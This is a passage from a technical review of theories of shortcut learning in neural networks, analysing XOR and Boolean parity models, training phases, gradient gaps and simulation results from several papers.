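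Solving the same equations over a longer time, with β^s = 2, β^c = 1 and λ = 0.1, shows that the minority margin falls to about −0.21 at time 2, then rises and becomes positive at about time 5.8, after which the model classifies every minority example correctly. The majority examples, which the model already fits well, have less and less effect on training, while the minority examples keep moving the model towards the core feature. The theorem's conditions therefore guarantee an early preference for the shortcut but not a lasting one.

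Fazla and Hashemi also let the strengths vary between examples. Whether a minority example's loss rises at first then depends on its own features, so a network may improve from the start on a bird against faint, blurry water while at first getting worse on a bird against an obvious lake. They tested their condition by training a linear model on the inputs (β_c·y, β_s·a), where a is the spurious attribute, and report a change in behaviour at β_s(1 − 2λ) = β_c. But the kernel strengths for this model are β_c² and β_s², so the theorem puts the boundary at β_s²(1 − 2λ) = β_c². At λ = 0.1, the two boundaries are at β_s/β_c = 1.25 and 1.12, which could easily be confused in a coarse experiment.

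All three conditions multiply a measure of how strongly the shortcut appears in the input by the shortcut's correlation with the label, 1 − 2λ. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) call these quantities availability and predictivity. They generated data with two latent features, varied both quantities, and measured how far models over-relied on the more available but less predictive feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it. An analysis based on the neural tangent kernel matched their experiments.

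The result for linear models makes sense if training runs to the best fit, because making a coordinate ten times larger doesn't change the best linear predictor. The coordinate's weight can shrink tenfold to compensate. Size still affects how fast a linear model learns the coordinate, and if training penalizes large weights, it also affects the final solution, as in the max-margin examples above. The kernel account shows that a nonlinear architecture can favour an available feature even without feature learning.

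### Training examples as players in a game

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to describe how reliance on the shortcut changes as the network's features change. They conclude that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut, while minibatch SGD favours the core feature. If this held in general, the randomness of SGD would protect against shortcuts.

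The analysis covers a fully connected ReLU network trained on the squared loss. Its main assumption is that the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one whose neurons detect the core feature and one whose neurons detect the shortcut, and that connections between the two have little lasting effect. The theory therefore describes only which subnetwork the training examples strengthen after the network has learned both features.

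Each example is a player with two strategies, in which its gradient mainly trains either the core subnetwork or the shortcut subnetwork. Its payoff is how much an update reduces its loss. Let C and S be the total training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have received, and let g, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly each strategy affects the other subnetwork. The payoffs are proportional to the following.

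| Strategy of the example | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A | −gA |
| Shortcut | gD | D |

Here A = 1 − C + gS and D = 1 − S − gC are the errors that remain for an example using each strategy, so a strategy's payoff is lower once it has fitted the example. After each round, more examples adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff, and each example also switches strategy at random with a small probability ε. The theorems identify what game theorists call the stochastically stable state, in which the population spends nearly all its time when training runs forever and ε then tends to zero.

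Under full-batch descent, each example's payoff depends on the strategies of the whole training set. For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples with g = 0.4, C = 0 and S = 0.2, so that the shortcut subnetwork has a small lead. The core strategy has the higher payoff only if at least 619 examples use it. It therefore takes 619 simultaneous mistakes to leave the state in which all examples use the shortcut, compared with 382 to leave the state in which all use the core feature. The shortcut state is the stable one because it is harder to leave.

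Minibatches change this because each example's payoff depends only on its own batch. A few examples that use the core strategy can land in the same batch by chance and do well, and the strategy then spreads as long as A is larger than D (here, 1.08 against 0.8). With batches of 10, the proof implies that at most 54 mistakes are enough to leave the shortcut state. This number depends on the batch size, not the size of the training set, so the core state becomes the stable one when the training set is large enough.

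The full-batch result requires the shortcut's lead to be small. The published theorem limits how far C may exceed S, but its proof limits how far S may exceed C, and the algebra supports the proof. If S rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example, the core strategy needs only 49.5% of the examples to be the better choice, and full-batch descent favours the core feature as well. In this model, there is less to gain from following a well-trained shortcut subnetwork because it leaves little error to reduce.

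The result also depends on the minus sign in the table. Before training, A and D are both 1, and the only asymmetry is that shortcut updates hurt core examples while core updates help shortcut examples. Li and colleagues assume that the two strategies are at right angles, which forces one of these two cross-effects to be negative, but which one is negative is a further assumption. If the signs were swapped, the same argument would imply that full-batch descent favours the core feature at the start.

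The theorems hold C and S within fixed limits, so Li and colleagues add a model in which both change over time. In this model, noise in the data makes training fade out as e^(−τt), which is meant to represent a network that increasingly memorises noise. This is equivalent to stopping a noiseless run at time 1/τ. If the share of core players stays fixed, the core subnetwork overtakes the shortcut subnetwork given enough training, but noisier data can effectively end training before that happens and leave the shortcut ahead. Noise from the optimiser makes the share of core players fluctuate, and for fixed C and S this pulls the average share towards one half. This helps the core strategy when it is losing, but would hurt it if it were winning.

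An experiment on coloured digits gives some support. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, but the gradients of individual examples clustered by colour after full-batch training and by digit after minibatch training. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with minibatches, but the test data had the same correlation as the training data, so this difference hardly measures reliance on colour. Minibatch training also takes many more steps per pass through the data, which could by itself give the network enough time to learn the core feature.

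To test the assumption of separate subnetworks, Li and colleagues refitted the last layer of a trained network with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three encoded the digit and a fourth encoded the colour. This supports the existence of separate subnetworks at the end of training, but doesn't show that they exist early on or that their gradients stay separate.

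In the proofs by Glasgow and by LaBonte and Muthukumar, a minibatch gradient is the average gradient over the data distribution plus a random error, and the batches are large enough to keep the accumulated error small. The average gradient determines which feature grows, and the noise has no preferred direction. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the noise instead determines the long-run outcome, but they do not derive its effect from the network's actual gradients. They acknowledge that their batches do not correspond exactly to real ones, because the batches divide up an "effective" number of examples, with each example weighted by the size of its error.

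The two approaches also differ in timescale. The game theorems let training time go to infinity before ε goes to zero, and the bound on the waiting time grows as a power of 1/ε, so they do not show that the core strategy takes over within a realistic training run. LaBonte and Muthukumar do train their network by minibatch SGD and find that the shortcut suppresses the core feature, so minibatches are not enough to prevent shortcut learning. A useful test would vary the batch size while keeping the number of steps fixed and measure accuracy on the minority group.

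### The order in which features appear

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that predicts which feature a two-layer network learns next, though it does not study shortcuts. The theory assumes very small initial weights, squared loss and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, the loss tends to stay flat for long periods and drop suddenly whenever the network learns a feature.

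Their approximation divides the neurons into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction with the highest utility, defined as the average product of the neuron's output and the network's remaining error. Its size r grows as

dr/dt = ηκ·U·r^(κ−1)

where U is the utility of its direction and κ depends on the architecture. A ReLU neuron with both layers trained has κ = 2 and grows exponentially. The cubic neurons of Deng and colleagues correspond to κ = 3, which gives their sudden growth. The first neuron to reach a fixed size becomes active, the active neurons then minimise the loss together, and the remaining dormant neurons continue with the new error.

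To apply the definition of utility to the XOR model, consider a ReLU neuron whose random input weight vector w has length 1. At the start of training, the remaining error is the label y. The shortcut contributes w₃(1 − 2λ)/2 to the average of y·max(0, w·x), and the core feature, the pair x₁, x₂, contributes about −0.4·w₁w₂. A typical weight has size 1/√d, so for d = 1,000 and λ = 0.1 these contributions have magnitudes of about 0.013 and 0.0004. Once a neuron has turned fully towards one of the features, the average is similar for both, at 0.40 for the shortcut and 0.35 for the pair. The network therefore learns the core feature late mainly because neurons take a long time to turn towards it.

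Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns the core feature even more slowly. As in the linear case, the best shortcut-only output is (1 − 2λ)x₃, which leaves the error y − (1 − 2λ)x₃. For given x₁ and x₂, the average of this error is y·[1 − (1 − 2λ)²], or 4λ(1 − λ)·y. The utility of any neuron that ignores x₃ is therefore multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), and the neuron turns and grows more slowly by the same factor.

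| λ | Utility left for the core feature | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.05 | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 0.01 | 4% | 25 times |

This calculation predicts that the core feature eventually catches up, but after a delay that grows steeply as the minority group becomes very small. This fits the pattern Qiu and colleagues reported for the time their networks needed. The calculation is only a rough guide to LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, because their logistic loss makes each example's contribution to the gradient depend on its margin.

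The evidence for the approximation also depends on the network. Kunin and colleagues prove that it matches gradient descent in the limit of vanishing initial weights only for diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron sees one input coordinate, and a general proof remains open. Their simulations agree well with it in other cases, including a network with squared activations that learns addition modulo 20. The target was a sum of three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. With small initial weights, networks learn different features at clearly separate times, whereas with larger ones the features can grow together.

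### Features that do not predict the label at all

In all the conditions above, the shortcut loses its advantage at λ = ½, where it no longer correlates with the label. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a failure that occurs without such a correlation. They analyse two-layer ReLU networks trained by SGD on data that combines predictive features with background features that are uncorrelated with the label. The networks learn both kinds of feature together, so their accuracy can fall when the background changes.

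Because the neurons are nonlinear, their weights for a background feature can grow even if the feature has the same average value μ in both classes. At the start of training, each example that makes a neuron fire changes the neuron's weight for this feature in proportion to the label y times the feature's value. Suppose the classes are balanced. If the neuron fires equally often for both classes, the contributions from positive and negative examples cancel. If it has come to fire only for positive examples, half of the data contributes μ and the other half contributes nothing, so the weight grows by an amount proportional to μ/2. A linear neuron responds to every example, so the contributions still cancel.

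This complicates the result of Deng and colleagues that balanced groups remove the gradient along the shortcut. In their data the spurious attribute is +1 and −1 equally often when the groups are balanced, so μ is zero and the network cannot come to depend on the attribute in this way. The same is true of every coordinate in the XOR model. Real backgrounds need not average to zero, so a network could still come to depend on them after balancing removes their correlation with the label. Zhang and colleagues also found that training a network to reproduce the internal representations of one that generalises was not enough to make it generalise. Failure on new backgrounds is therefore not sufficient evidence that a network learned a spurious correlation.

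## Simulated training runs compared with the predicted phases

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem applies as d, the number of input coordinates, becomes very large. If λ is far enough below 1/log d, then after a number of steps of order log(d)/η or slightly fewer, the network gets almost every majority example right and almost every minority example wrong. The proof divides these steps into a first phase, which has two parts called Ia and Ib, and a second phase, called II. LaBonte and Muthukumar also trained small networks on the XOR data and plotted each neuron's weights, so the phases of the proof can be compared with actual training curves.

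### The main run

The main run uses d = 100, λ = 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05, 10 neurons and fresh batches of 5,000 examples. Each neuron starts with an input weight vector of length 0.01 (the initialisation scale, θ) and a second-layer weight of +0.01 or −0.01. A single input weight therefore typically starts with a magnitude of about 0.001.

The plots track four parts of each neuron's input weights. The shortcut part is the weight on x₃. The core part lies along the direction in the first two coordinates that helps the neuron predict XOR. This direction is (1, −1) if the neuron's second-layer weight is positive and (1, 1) if it is negative. The opposing part lies along the direction that would make the neuron's XOR prediction worse. The orthogonal part is the remaining d − 3 weights.

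In the first few steps (phase Ia), the main change is that some neurons' weights on x₃ switch sign. A neuron helps predict the label from x₃ if its weight on x₃ has the same sign as its second-layer weight, but about half of all neurons start with opposite signs. In those neurons, the weight on x₃ shrinks to zero, changes sign and grows again. Because the plots show lengths, these curves fall to zero and then rise instead of crossing it.

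The weights grow in the order that the proof predicts. In phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially and become larger than the other three parts. In phase II, they keep growing, but more slowly, while the core parts remain small.

### Phase lengths

The proof gives the length of each phase only up to an unknown constant factor. The table shows the predicted lengths for the main run if every constant is 1, using natural logarithms. The last column is a rough estimate from the proof's growth equations, which contain numerical coefficients.

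| Phase | Length, up to a constant | Steps if the constant is 1 | Phase then ends at step | End estimated from the growth equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Ib | log log d / η | 31 | 35 | 75 |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | 152 | 187 | 340 |

Early in training, each step adds η(½ − λ) = 0.02 times a neuron's second-layer weight to its shortcut weight, and 0.02 times its shortcut weight to its second-layer weight. If the shortcut weight starts at −0.001 and the second-layer weight at 0.01, the shortcut weight gains about 0.0002 per step and crosses zero after about 5 steps. Once the two weights are similar in size, both grow by about 2% per step and double every 35 steps.

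The proof's first phase ends when the shortcut weight clearly dominates, meaning it is at least about √log d, or 2.1, times the orthogonal part. By step 35, a shortcut weight that started near zero is only about 0.008, still less than the orthogonal part's 0.01. It passes 0.021, which is 2.1 times 0.01, at about step 75. The second phase ends when the majority margin is of order log log d. If the constant factor is also 1 here, the margin has to reach 1.5, which takes until about step 340.

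Setting the constants to 1 therefore gives roughly the right length for phase Ia but makes the first two phases together, and the whole run, about half as long as the growth equations imply. LaBonte and Muthukumar compare the phases with the curves by eye and do not fit growth rates or constants. They describe the simulations as a visualisation of the theory and report no error bars. So the main run supports the order of the phases and the curves' general shape, but it does not test the formulas for how long each phase lasts.

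### Distance from the theorem's conditions

The theorem requires some quantities to be much smaller or much larger than certain expressions in d. The next table gives the values of these expressions, without constants, for the main run and for a larger run with d = 1,000.

| Quantity | Condition | Bare value at d = 100 | Main run | Bare value at d = 1,000 | Larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | well below 1/log d | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
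| Number of neurons | well above log⁵ d | 2,070 | 10 | 15,700 | 100 |
| Learning rate | well below 1/log³ d | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | well above d·log⁶(d)/θ² | 10 billion | 5,000 | 110 trillion | 5,000 |

Only λ satisfies its bound, and in the main run it does so by a factor of only about two. In that run, the width is about 200 times too small, the learning rate five times too large and the batch size about two million times too small.

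No feasible simulation could meet all the conditions in this form. The theorem also requires θ to be well above d^(−C/2) and well below log^(−5C)(d), for a large constant C. Both bounds can hold only if √d is greater than log⁵ d. At d = 100, √d is 10 and log⁵ d is about 2,070. Apart from very small d, the inequality holds only once d reaches about 3 × 10¹⁵, whatever the value of C. But the conditions are sufficient for the proof and may be far stricter than the behaviour requires.

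In the main run, the shortcut dominates even though the network has only 10 neurons and the batches are small by the theorem's standard. The run therefore extends the evidence to settings the proof does not cover. It cannot confirm the theorem in the settings the proof covers, and agreement at a single value of d is weak evidence of how the phases change as d grows.

The theorem's batch-size condition matters in the second phase of the simulation but not in the first. At the start of the main run, the average gradient along a typical neuron's core direction is about 0.0004, while the sampling noise from a batch of 5,000 is about 0.0001, so the core feature's early growth is visible above the noise. In the second phase, the second-layer weights are hundreds of times larger and amplify the noise. By about step 340, the accumulated noise along the core direction is roughly 0.005, or five times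 the typical starting weight. The theorem's much larger batches prevent this buildup, but in the simulation, chance variation in the batches may determine which neurons later learn the core feature and how soon.

*On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* studies how batch size changes the speed at which a model learns the core feature. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts more with larger learning rates and smaller batches. It proves an effect of this kind in linear models and also finds it in deep networks. The main run has a larger learning rate and smaller batches than the theorem's conditions, so by this result its settings should, if anything, help the core feature, but the shortcut still gets ahead.

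At d = 100, the main run is also too small to test Glasgow's contrast between learned features, which need about d examples, and fixed features, which need about d². There are 4,950 pairs of coordinates, so a single batch contains more examples than there are pairs, and 187 steps use 935,000 examples, about 94 times d². The simulation shows that the shortcut can stay ahead even with this much data, but it doesn't show whether the number of examples needed grows like d or like d².

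### Runs with larger λ

LaBonte and Muthukumar repeated the main run with several values of λ and compared the results with a network trained on XOR without a shortcut. The other settings stayed the same. When λ was large enough, several neurons learned the core feature around step 500. The shortcut weights grew exponentially at first, as in the main run, and later fell.

The neurons then separated into two subnetworks, one with large core weights and small shortcut weights, and the other with the reverse. More neurons joined the core subnetwork as λ increased, but some still responded to the shortcut even at large λ. Qiu and colleagues also found separate subnetworks and a persistent shortcut in their experiments. With only 10 neurons, however, the random starting weights can change the size of a subnetwork by one or two neurons, so establishing how subnetwork size depends on λ would take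 repeated runs.

Another set of runs used 50 neurons and recorded the average margin of each group in every batch. Because the batches contain only new examples, these averages also measure performance on unseen data. At small λ, the two groups' average margins were about equal in size and opposite in sign, as the proof predicts, so the network confidently misclassified the minority group. At larger λ, the minority margin recovered and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

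LaBonte and Muthukumar associate this recovery with values of λ well above 1/log d. The theorem covers only values well below 1/log d and does not prove that the network learns XOR at larger values. The two cases cannot be clearly separated at d = 100, because 1/log d is 0.22 and λ cannot exceed ½, which is only 2.3 times as large.

### Why the shortcut weights fall

Two possible explanations for the fall in the shortcut weights differ in the order of events. In their discussion of the simulations, LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the shortcut weights grow past their equilibrium and then shrink, so they suppress the core feature less and it can grow.

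Their appendix analyses a simplified version of the dynamics that points to the opposite order. Without a core feature, the shortcut weight approaches its equilibrium steadily and never passes it. At equilibrium the majority margin is

γ* = log((1−λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.1, the equilibrium is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence under the logistic loss and matches how often the shortcut is right. Near equilibrium, each step at the main run's learning rate closes only about 2% of the remaining gap, far too little to overshoot. In the simplified dynamics, the shortcut weight falls below equilibrium only when the core weight grows. This growth increases the margins of the majority examples, which then push the shortcut weight up less, while the minority examples continue to push it down.

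The plotted curves could help decide between these explanations. If the first is correct, the shortcut weights should start to fall while the core weights are still negligible. If the second is correct, the core weights should start to grow first. Minibatch noise could obscure the order in a single run, so the comparison would need several random starts.

### When the core feature catches up

The simplified dynamics also predict when the core feature catches up. They follow a single representative neuron and assume that its second-layer weight and shortcut weight stay equal in size. Once the shortcut is at equilibrium, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

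R(λ) = 2λ(1−λ)·γ*

per unit of η·t, where t is the number of steps. The factor 2λ(1−λ) comes from the slope of the loss. It starts at ½ and then falls to 4λ(1−λ) of that value, the same reduction as in the earlier calculation for squared loss.

If w_sp and w_sig are the starting sizes of the shortcut and core weights, the number of steps until the core weight catches up is about

(1/η) · [log(√γ*/w_sp)/(½ − λ) + log(√γ*/w_sig)/R(λ)]

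The first term is the time the shortcut takes to reach equilibrium, and the second is the time the core feature then takes to catch up. The formula leaves out a further delay that depends on λ but not on w_sig. With η = 0.05, w_sp = 0.01 and w_sig = 0.001, the formula gives the following times.

| λ | Majority margin at equilibrium | Steps until the core weight catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1,900 |
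| 0.05 | 2.9 | 760 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 620 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 640 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 840 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1,490 |

For moderate λ, these times are similar in scale to the step 500 at which neurons picked up the core feature in the simulations. The main run should also be interpreted with caution, because at λ = 0.1 the core feature would catch up at about step 620, well after the predicted end of phase II. The network could therefore suppress the core feature during the three phases and still learn XOR if training continues.

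The predictions at the upper end of the table are less plausible. At λ = ½ there is no shortcut, and Glasgow's proof shows that the network learns XOR in about log(d)/η steps, so a correlation close to zero should cause little delay. The formula predicts a long delay because it ties the second-layer weight to the shortcut weight, so when the shortcut is weak, both weights are small and the core weight grows slowly. In a real network, the core feature can make the second-layer weight grow without the shortcut.

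The simulated subnetworks also conflict with the formula, which describes a core weight overtaking the shortcut weight in the same neuron. In the simulations, the two features end up in different neurons, so the network might start to classify minority examples correctly before or after the predicted crossing.

### Larger inputs and smaller initial weights

LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations with d = 1,000, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01. One used 100 neurons and θ = 0.001, and another used 10 neurons and θ = 0.0001. They present both as further examples of the phase transitions in the main run. With all constants equal to 1, the formulas give these lengths in steps:

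| Phase | d = 100, θ = 0.01 | d = 1,000, θ = 0.001 | d = 1,000, θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Ib | 31 | 193 | 193 |
| II | 152 | 1,048 | 1,278 |

Most of the increase from d = 100 to d = 1,000 comes from the learning rate, which is five times smaller and so makes every phase five times longer. At the same learning rate, phase Ia would be shorter at d = 1,000 than at d = 100, and phase Ib would be only 27% longer. The width and the initialisation scale also changed, so these runs show that the pattern appears under more than one set of settings, but they cannot isolate the effect of d.

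The runs that vary λ at d = 100 allow a cleaner comparison because LaBonte and Muthukumar repeated them with θ = 0.0001 and kept the dimension, width, learning rate and batch size the same. Making the initial weights 100 times smaller should delay the shortcut by log(100)/(η(½ − λ)) steps, or about 230 at λ = 0.1. According to the catch-up formula, the smaller starting core weight should add a similar delay. But batch noise in the second phase is hundreds of times larger than this starting weight, so most of the second delay may not appear. Comparing the two sets of curves at the same λ could test both predictions.

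### Measurements that would test the scaling

Phase Ia would be the easiest to measure. It ends at the last step at which any neuron's shortcut weight and second-layer weight have opposite signs. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the formula with a constant of 1 gives 215 steps for d = 100, 83 for d = 1,000 and 30 for d = 10,000. The ratios between these numbers do not depend on the constant, so an experiment could test them even if the constant is unknown. Phase Ib would be much harder to test because log log d grows by only 45% over the same range.

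The threshold in λ also changes slowly. Because 1/log d falls only from 0.22 at d = 100 to 0.11 at d = 10,000, an experiment would need closely spaced values of λ, many random starts for each, and a fixed stopping rule, such as training for a set multiple of log(d)/η steps. In the simplified dynamics, the catch-up time at fixed λ also grows roughly in proportion to log d, so the threshold would approach a constant instead of falling like 1/log d. The theorem allows this because it guarantees suppression below its bound but does not rule it out above.

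To measure the catch-up time, an experiment could record when the largest core weight first exceeds the largest shortcut weight, and when the average minority margin becomes positive. The formula predicts that the first of these times roughly triples as λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Repeating the runs with larger batches would show how much the result depends on sampling noise. These experiments would take fairly little compute at d = 100, since LaBonte and Muthukumar ran their simulations on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which they note was more than they needed.

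## Experiments on Boolean data with harder features

In the XOR model, the shortcut is a single coordinate and the core feature is a product of two, so an experimenter can change how often the shortcut predicts the label correctly but not how hard either feature is to learn. Qiu and colleagues built a dataset in which both can be varied.

### Separate controls for difficulty and correlation

Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The core feature f_c is a function of c of these coordinates, the shortcut f_s is a function of s others, and the rest are noise. Both functions output +1 or −1, and the label is f_c. With probability λ, an example comes from the inputs where f_c and f_s disagree, and otherwise from those where they agree. The XOR model is the special case with f_c = −x₁x₂ and f_s = x₃.

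The correlation between the label and the product of a set of coordinates shows what a network can learn from that set. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the shortcut is balanced (+1 and −1 equally often), this correlation is the same for a set of core coordinates as it would be without a shortcut. For a set of shortcut coordinates, it is 1 − 2λ times the product's correlation with f_s, and for a set that mixes the two kinds, it is zero. Making the shortcut more reliable therefore doesn't reduce the core feature's correlation with the label. If the network then learns the core feature more slowly, the cause must be how the two features interact during training.

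### Parities and staircases

A parity is the product of its coordinates. For example, the parity of (+1, −1, −1) is +1. Changing the sign of any one coordinate changes the sign of the product, so knowing only two of the three coordinates doesn't help predict the parity. XOR is a parity of degree 2, up to sign.

A staircase adds up products that each contain one more coordinate than the last. The staircase of degree 3 is

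x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Qiu and colleagues use the sign of this sum and count zero as positive. For (+1, −1, −1) the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output is +1. For random inputs, the three products are independent coin flips and the output is their majority vote. The first coordinate alone therefore predicts the output correctly 75% of the time, and a network can improve by adding one coordinate at a time.

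Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity called the leap. Write a function as a sum of products and add the products one by one, in the most favourable order. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any single product brings in. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1, while the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4. They conjecture that online SGD with one example per step needs about

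d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using a two-layer network and training one layer at a time.

In one simulation, a network with 300 neurons learned a sum of four products in d = 100 dimensions. The products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, each including all the coordinates of the one before. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next set of coordinates, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. When a network learns a single parity, the error drops only once, because no product of fewer coordinates helps to predict the parity.

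However, the weights can still be changing while the loss is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that several kinds of network learn parities abruptly, and shows that SGD finds the relevant coordinates by gradually amplifying a small difference between their gradients and those of the irrelevant coordinates, rather than by random search. This progress does not show up in the loss or the error.

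By this measure, the shortcut in the XOR model is hardly easier than the core feature. The shortcut has leap 1 and the core feature has leap 2, so the conjecture gives about d steps for both, and the shortcut is faster only by logarithmic factors. The gap is much larger for parities of degrees 4 and 10, which would need about d³ and d⁹ steps.

### The gradient gap at the start of training

Qiu and colleagues calculate this gap for a ReLU neuron whose input weights all start at +1. If d is odd, the neuron takes a majority vote, firing when most coordinates are positive. The gradient on coordinate j depends on the average of y·xⱼ over the inputs that make the neuron fire. If the label is a parity of degree c and j is one of its coordinates, y·xⱼ is the product of the other c − 1 coordinates. If j is irrelevant, y·xⱼ is a product of c + 1 coordinates. The gradient therefore depends on how well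 the majority vote correlates with products of c − 1 or c + 1 coordinates.

Let ξ_k be the correlation between the majority vote and a product of k coordinates, which is a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. The gradient on a relevant coordinate then differs from the gradient on an irrelevant one by an amount proportional to

shortcut: (½ − λ)·(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})  core: ½·(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

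For odd k, the size of ξ_k shrinks as d^(−k/2). With a shortcut of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the leading terms are ξ₃ and ξ₉, of order d^(−3/2) and d^(−9/2), so the shortcut's gradient gap is larger than the core feature's by a factor of order d³. Qiu and colleagues give the exponent as −(k−1)/2, which leads to the same ratio.

The constant matters at the sizes used in experiments. The ratio approaches (1 − 2λ)·d³/105 for large d. At λ = 0.1, the exact formula for ξ_k gives a ratio of about 6,100 for d = 101 but only 16 for d = 21, where d³ is 9,261. The experiments on parity difficulty used inputs with 20 coordinates, so the shortcut's advantage there was probably closer to 16 than to several thousand. Powers of d also exaggerate the difference in the number of possible sets. With 20 coordinates, there are 4,845 sets of four and 184,756 sets of ten, only 38 times as many.

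Even a 16-fold difference can cause a long delay when batches are small. At d = 21 and λ = 0.1, the sampling noise in the gradient from a batch of 64 is about 20 times the shortcut's gap and 330 times the core feature's gap. If the weights stayed near their starting values, the accumulated gradient would exceed the accumulated noise after about 400 steps for the shortcut and 110,000 for the core feature. In practice the weights grow, which changes these numbers, but the calculation shows why the network can seem to make no progress on a core parity long after it has learned the shortcut.

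The gradient gap can be used to prove that the network learns the shortcut, but the proof covers only a modified training procedure. This procedure takes one large step on the first layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the second layer. The proof also requires at least about 2^s neurons for a parity of degree s, or over 1,000 for degree 10. The networks in the experiments learned such parities with 100 neurons and ordinary SGD, so the proof's conditions are stricter than necessary.

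### Time needed to learn the core feature

In the standard setup, Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 100 on fresh batches of 64 examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.5. An epoch means 10,000 new examples, or about 156 steps. They counted the epochs until the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, equivalent to 97.5% accuracy, on data in which the two groups were equally large. In two of the three comparisons, each result is based on 30 runs.

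Adding a shortcut delayed learning of the core feature, and simpler shortcuts delayed it more. The delay persisted even when the shortcut was nearly as complex as the core feature. With parities, results varied considerably between runs when the shortcut was both complex and strongly correlated with the label. With staircases, repeated runs gave similar results, and the effect of the shortcut's simplicity was clearer.

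The steep slowdown at strong correlations began once the shortcut agreed with the label in about 80% of examples (λ = 0.2). Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this threshold. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when the correlation is strong enough. This doesn't fit the observed threshold for parities of degrees 4 and 10. At d = 21, the shortcut's gap already exceeds the core feature's when λ falls below about 0.475, a much weaker correlation than the one where the slowdown began.

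The other reason is that a strongly correlated shortcut is harder to unlearn. In a related effect, a fully learned shortcut shrinks the core feature's gradient, multiplying it by 4λ(1−λ). This factor changes smoothly, so the apparent threshold may be where a continuous curve becomes steep.

The network eventually learned the core feature even at λ = 0.01, where an epoch contains only about 100 minority examples and about half of all batches of 64 contain none. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because a network of this width with 20 inputs has roughly 2,200 weights, while there are more than a million possible input vectors.

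With a fixed training set, the delay can become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 parity examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and results depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, strong spurious correlations still significantly reduced final performance. The network can probably fit the remaining minority examples individually before it finds the core parity, which leaves little gradient for learning it.

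### Separate neurons for the two features

By late in training, most neurons had large weights on the coordinates of only one feature. The neurons that specialised in the shortcut did so early and mostly stayed that way. The neurons that eventually learned the core feature had not shown an early spike in their weights on the shortcut coordinates. In a four-layer network trained on staircases, the division also held across layers, with core neurons in one layer connecting mainly to core neurons in the layer below.

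Qiu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for parities. Suppose a neuron's weights on the shortcut coordinates are so large that these coordinates alone determine whether it fires. Given the label and the shortcut coordinates, each core coordinate on its own is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the existing core neurons respond equally strongly to every input, the neuron's average gradient on each core coordinate is then zero. Such a neuron therefore cannot easily switch to the core feature, and a small network may have too few other neurons to learn it.

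The explanation assumes that the network's neurons have already split into two groups. It does not show why they split, or that the groups stay separate throughout training.

### Keeping or forgetting the shortcut

A network can stop relying on a feature in its predictions but still represent it internally, so Qiu and colleagues also measured the decoded correlation. They fitted a new linear classifier to the last hidden layer, using balanced data, and tested how well it could recover each feature. A high decoded correlation shows that the layer contains information about the feature, but the original network may not use it.

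For parities of degrees 4 and 10, the decoded correlation of the shortcut stayed high after the network learned the core feature if the original correlation was strong. The total weight in the shortcut neurons also stayed high, and a penalty on large weights did not remove it. When the shortcut agreed with the label in only about 60% of examples (λ = 0.4), both measures fell as the network learned the core feature.

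The logistic loss gives a reason to keep some of the shortcut. Suppose the core subnetwork adds γ_c to every example's margin, while the shortcut subnetwork adds γ_s to majority margins and subtracts it from minority margins. For a given γ_c, the value of γ_s that minimises the average loss is:

| λ | Core not learned (γ_c = 0) | γ_c = 2 | γ_c very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
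| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

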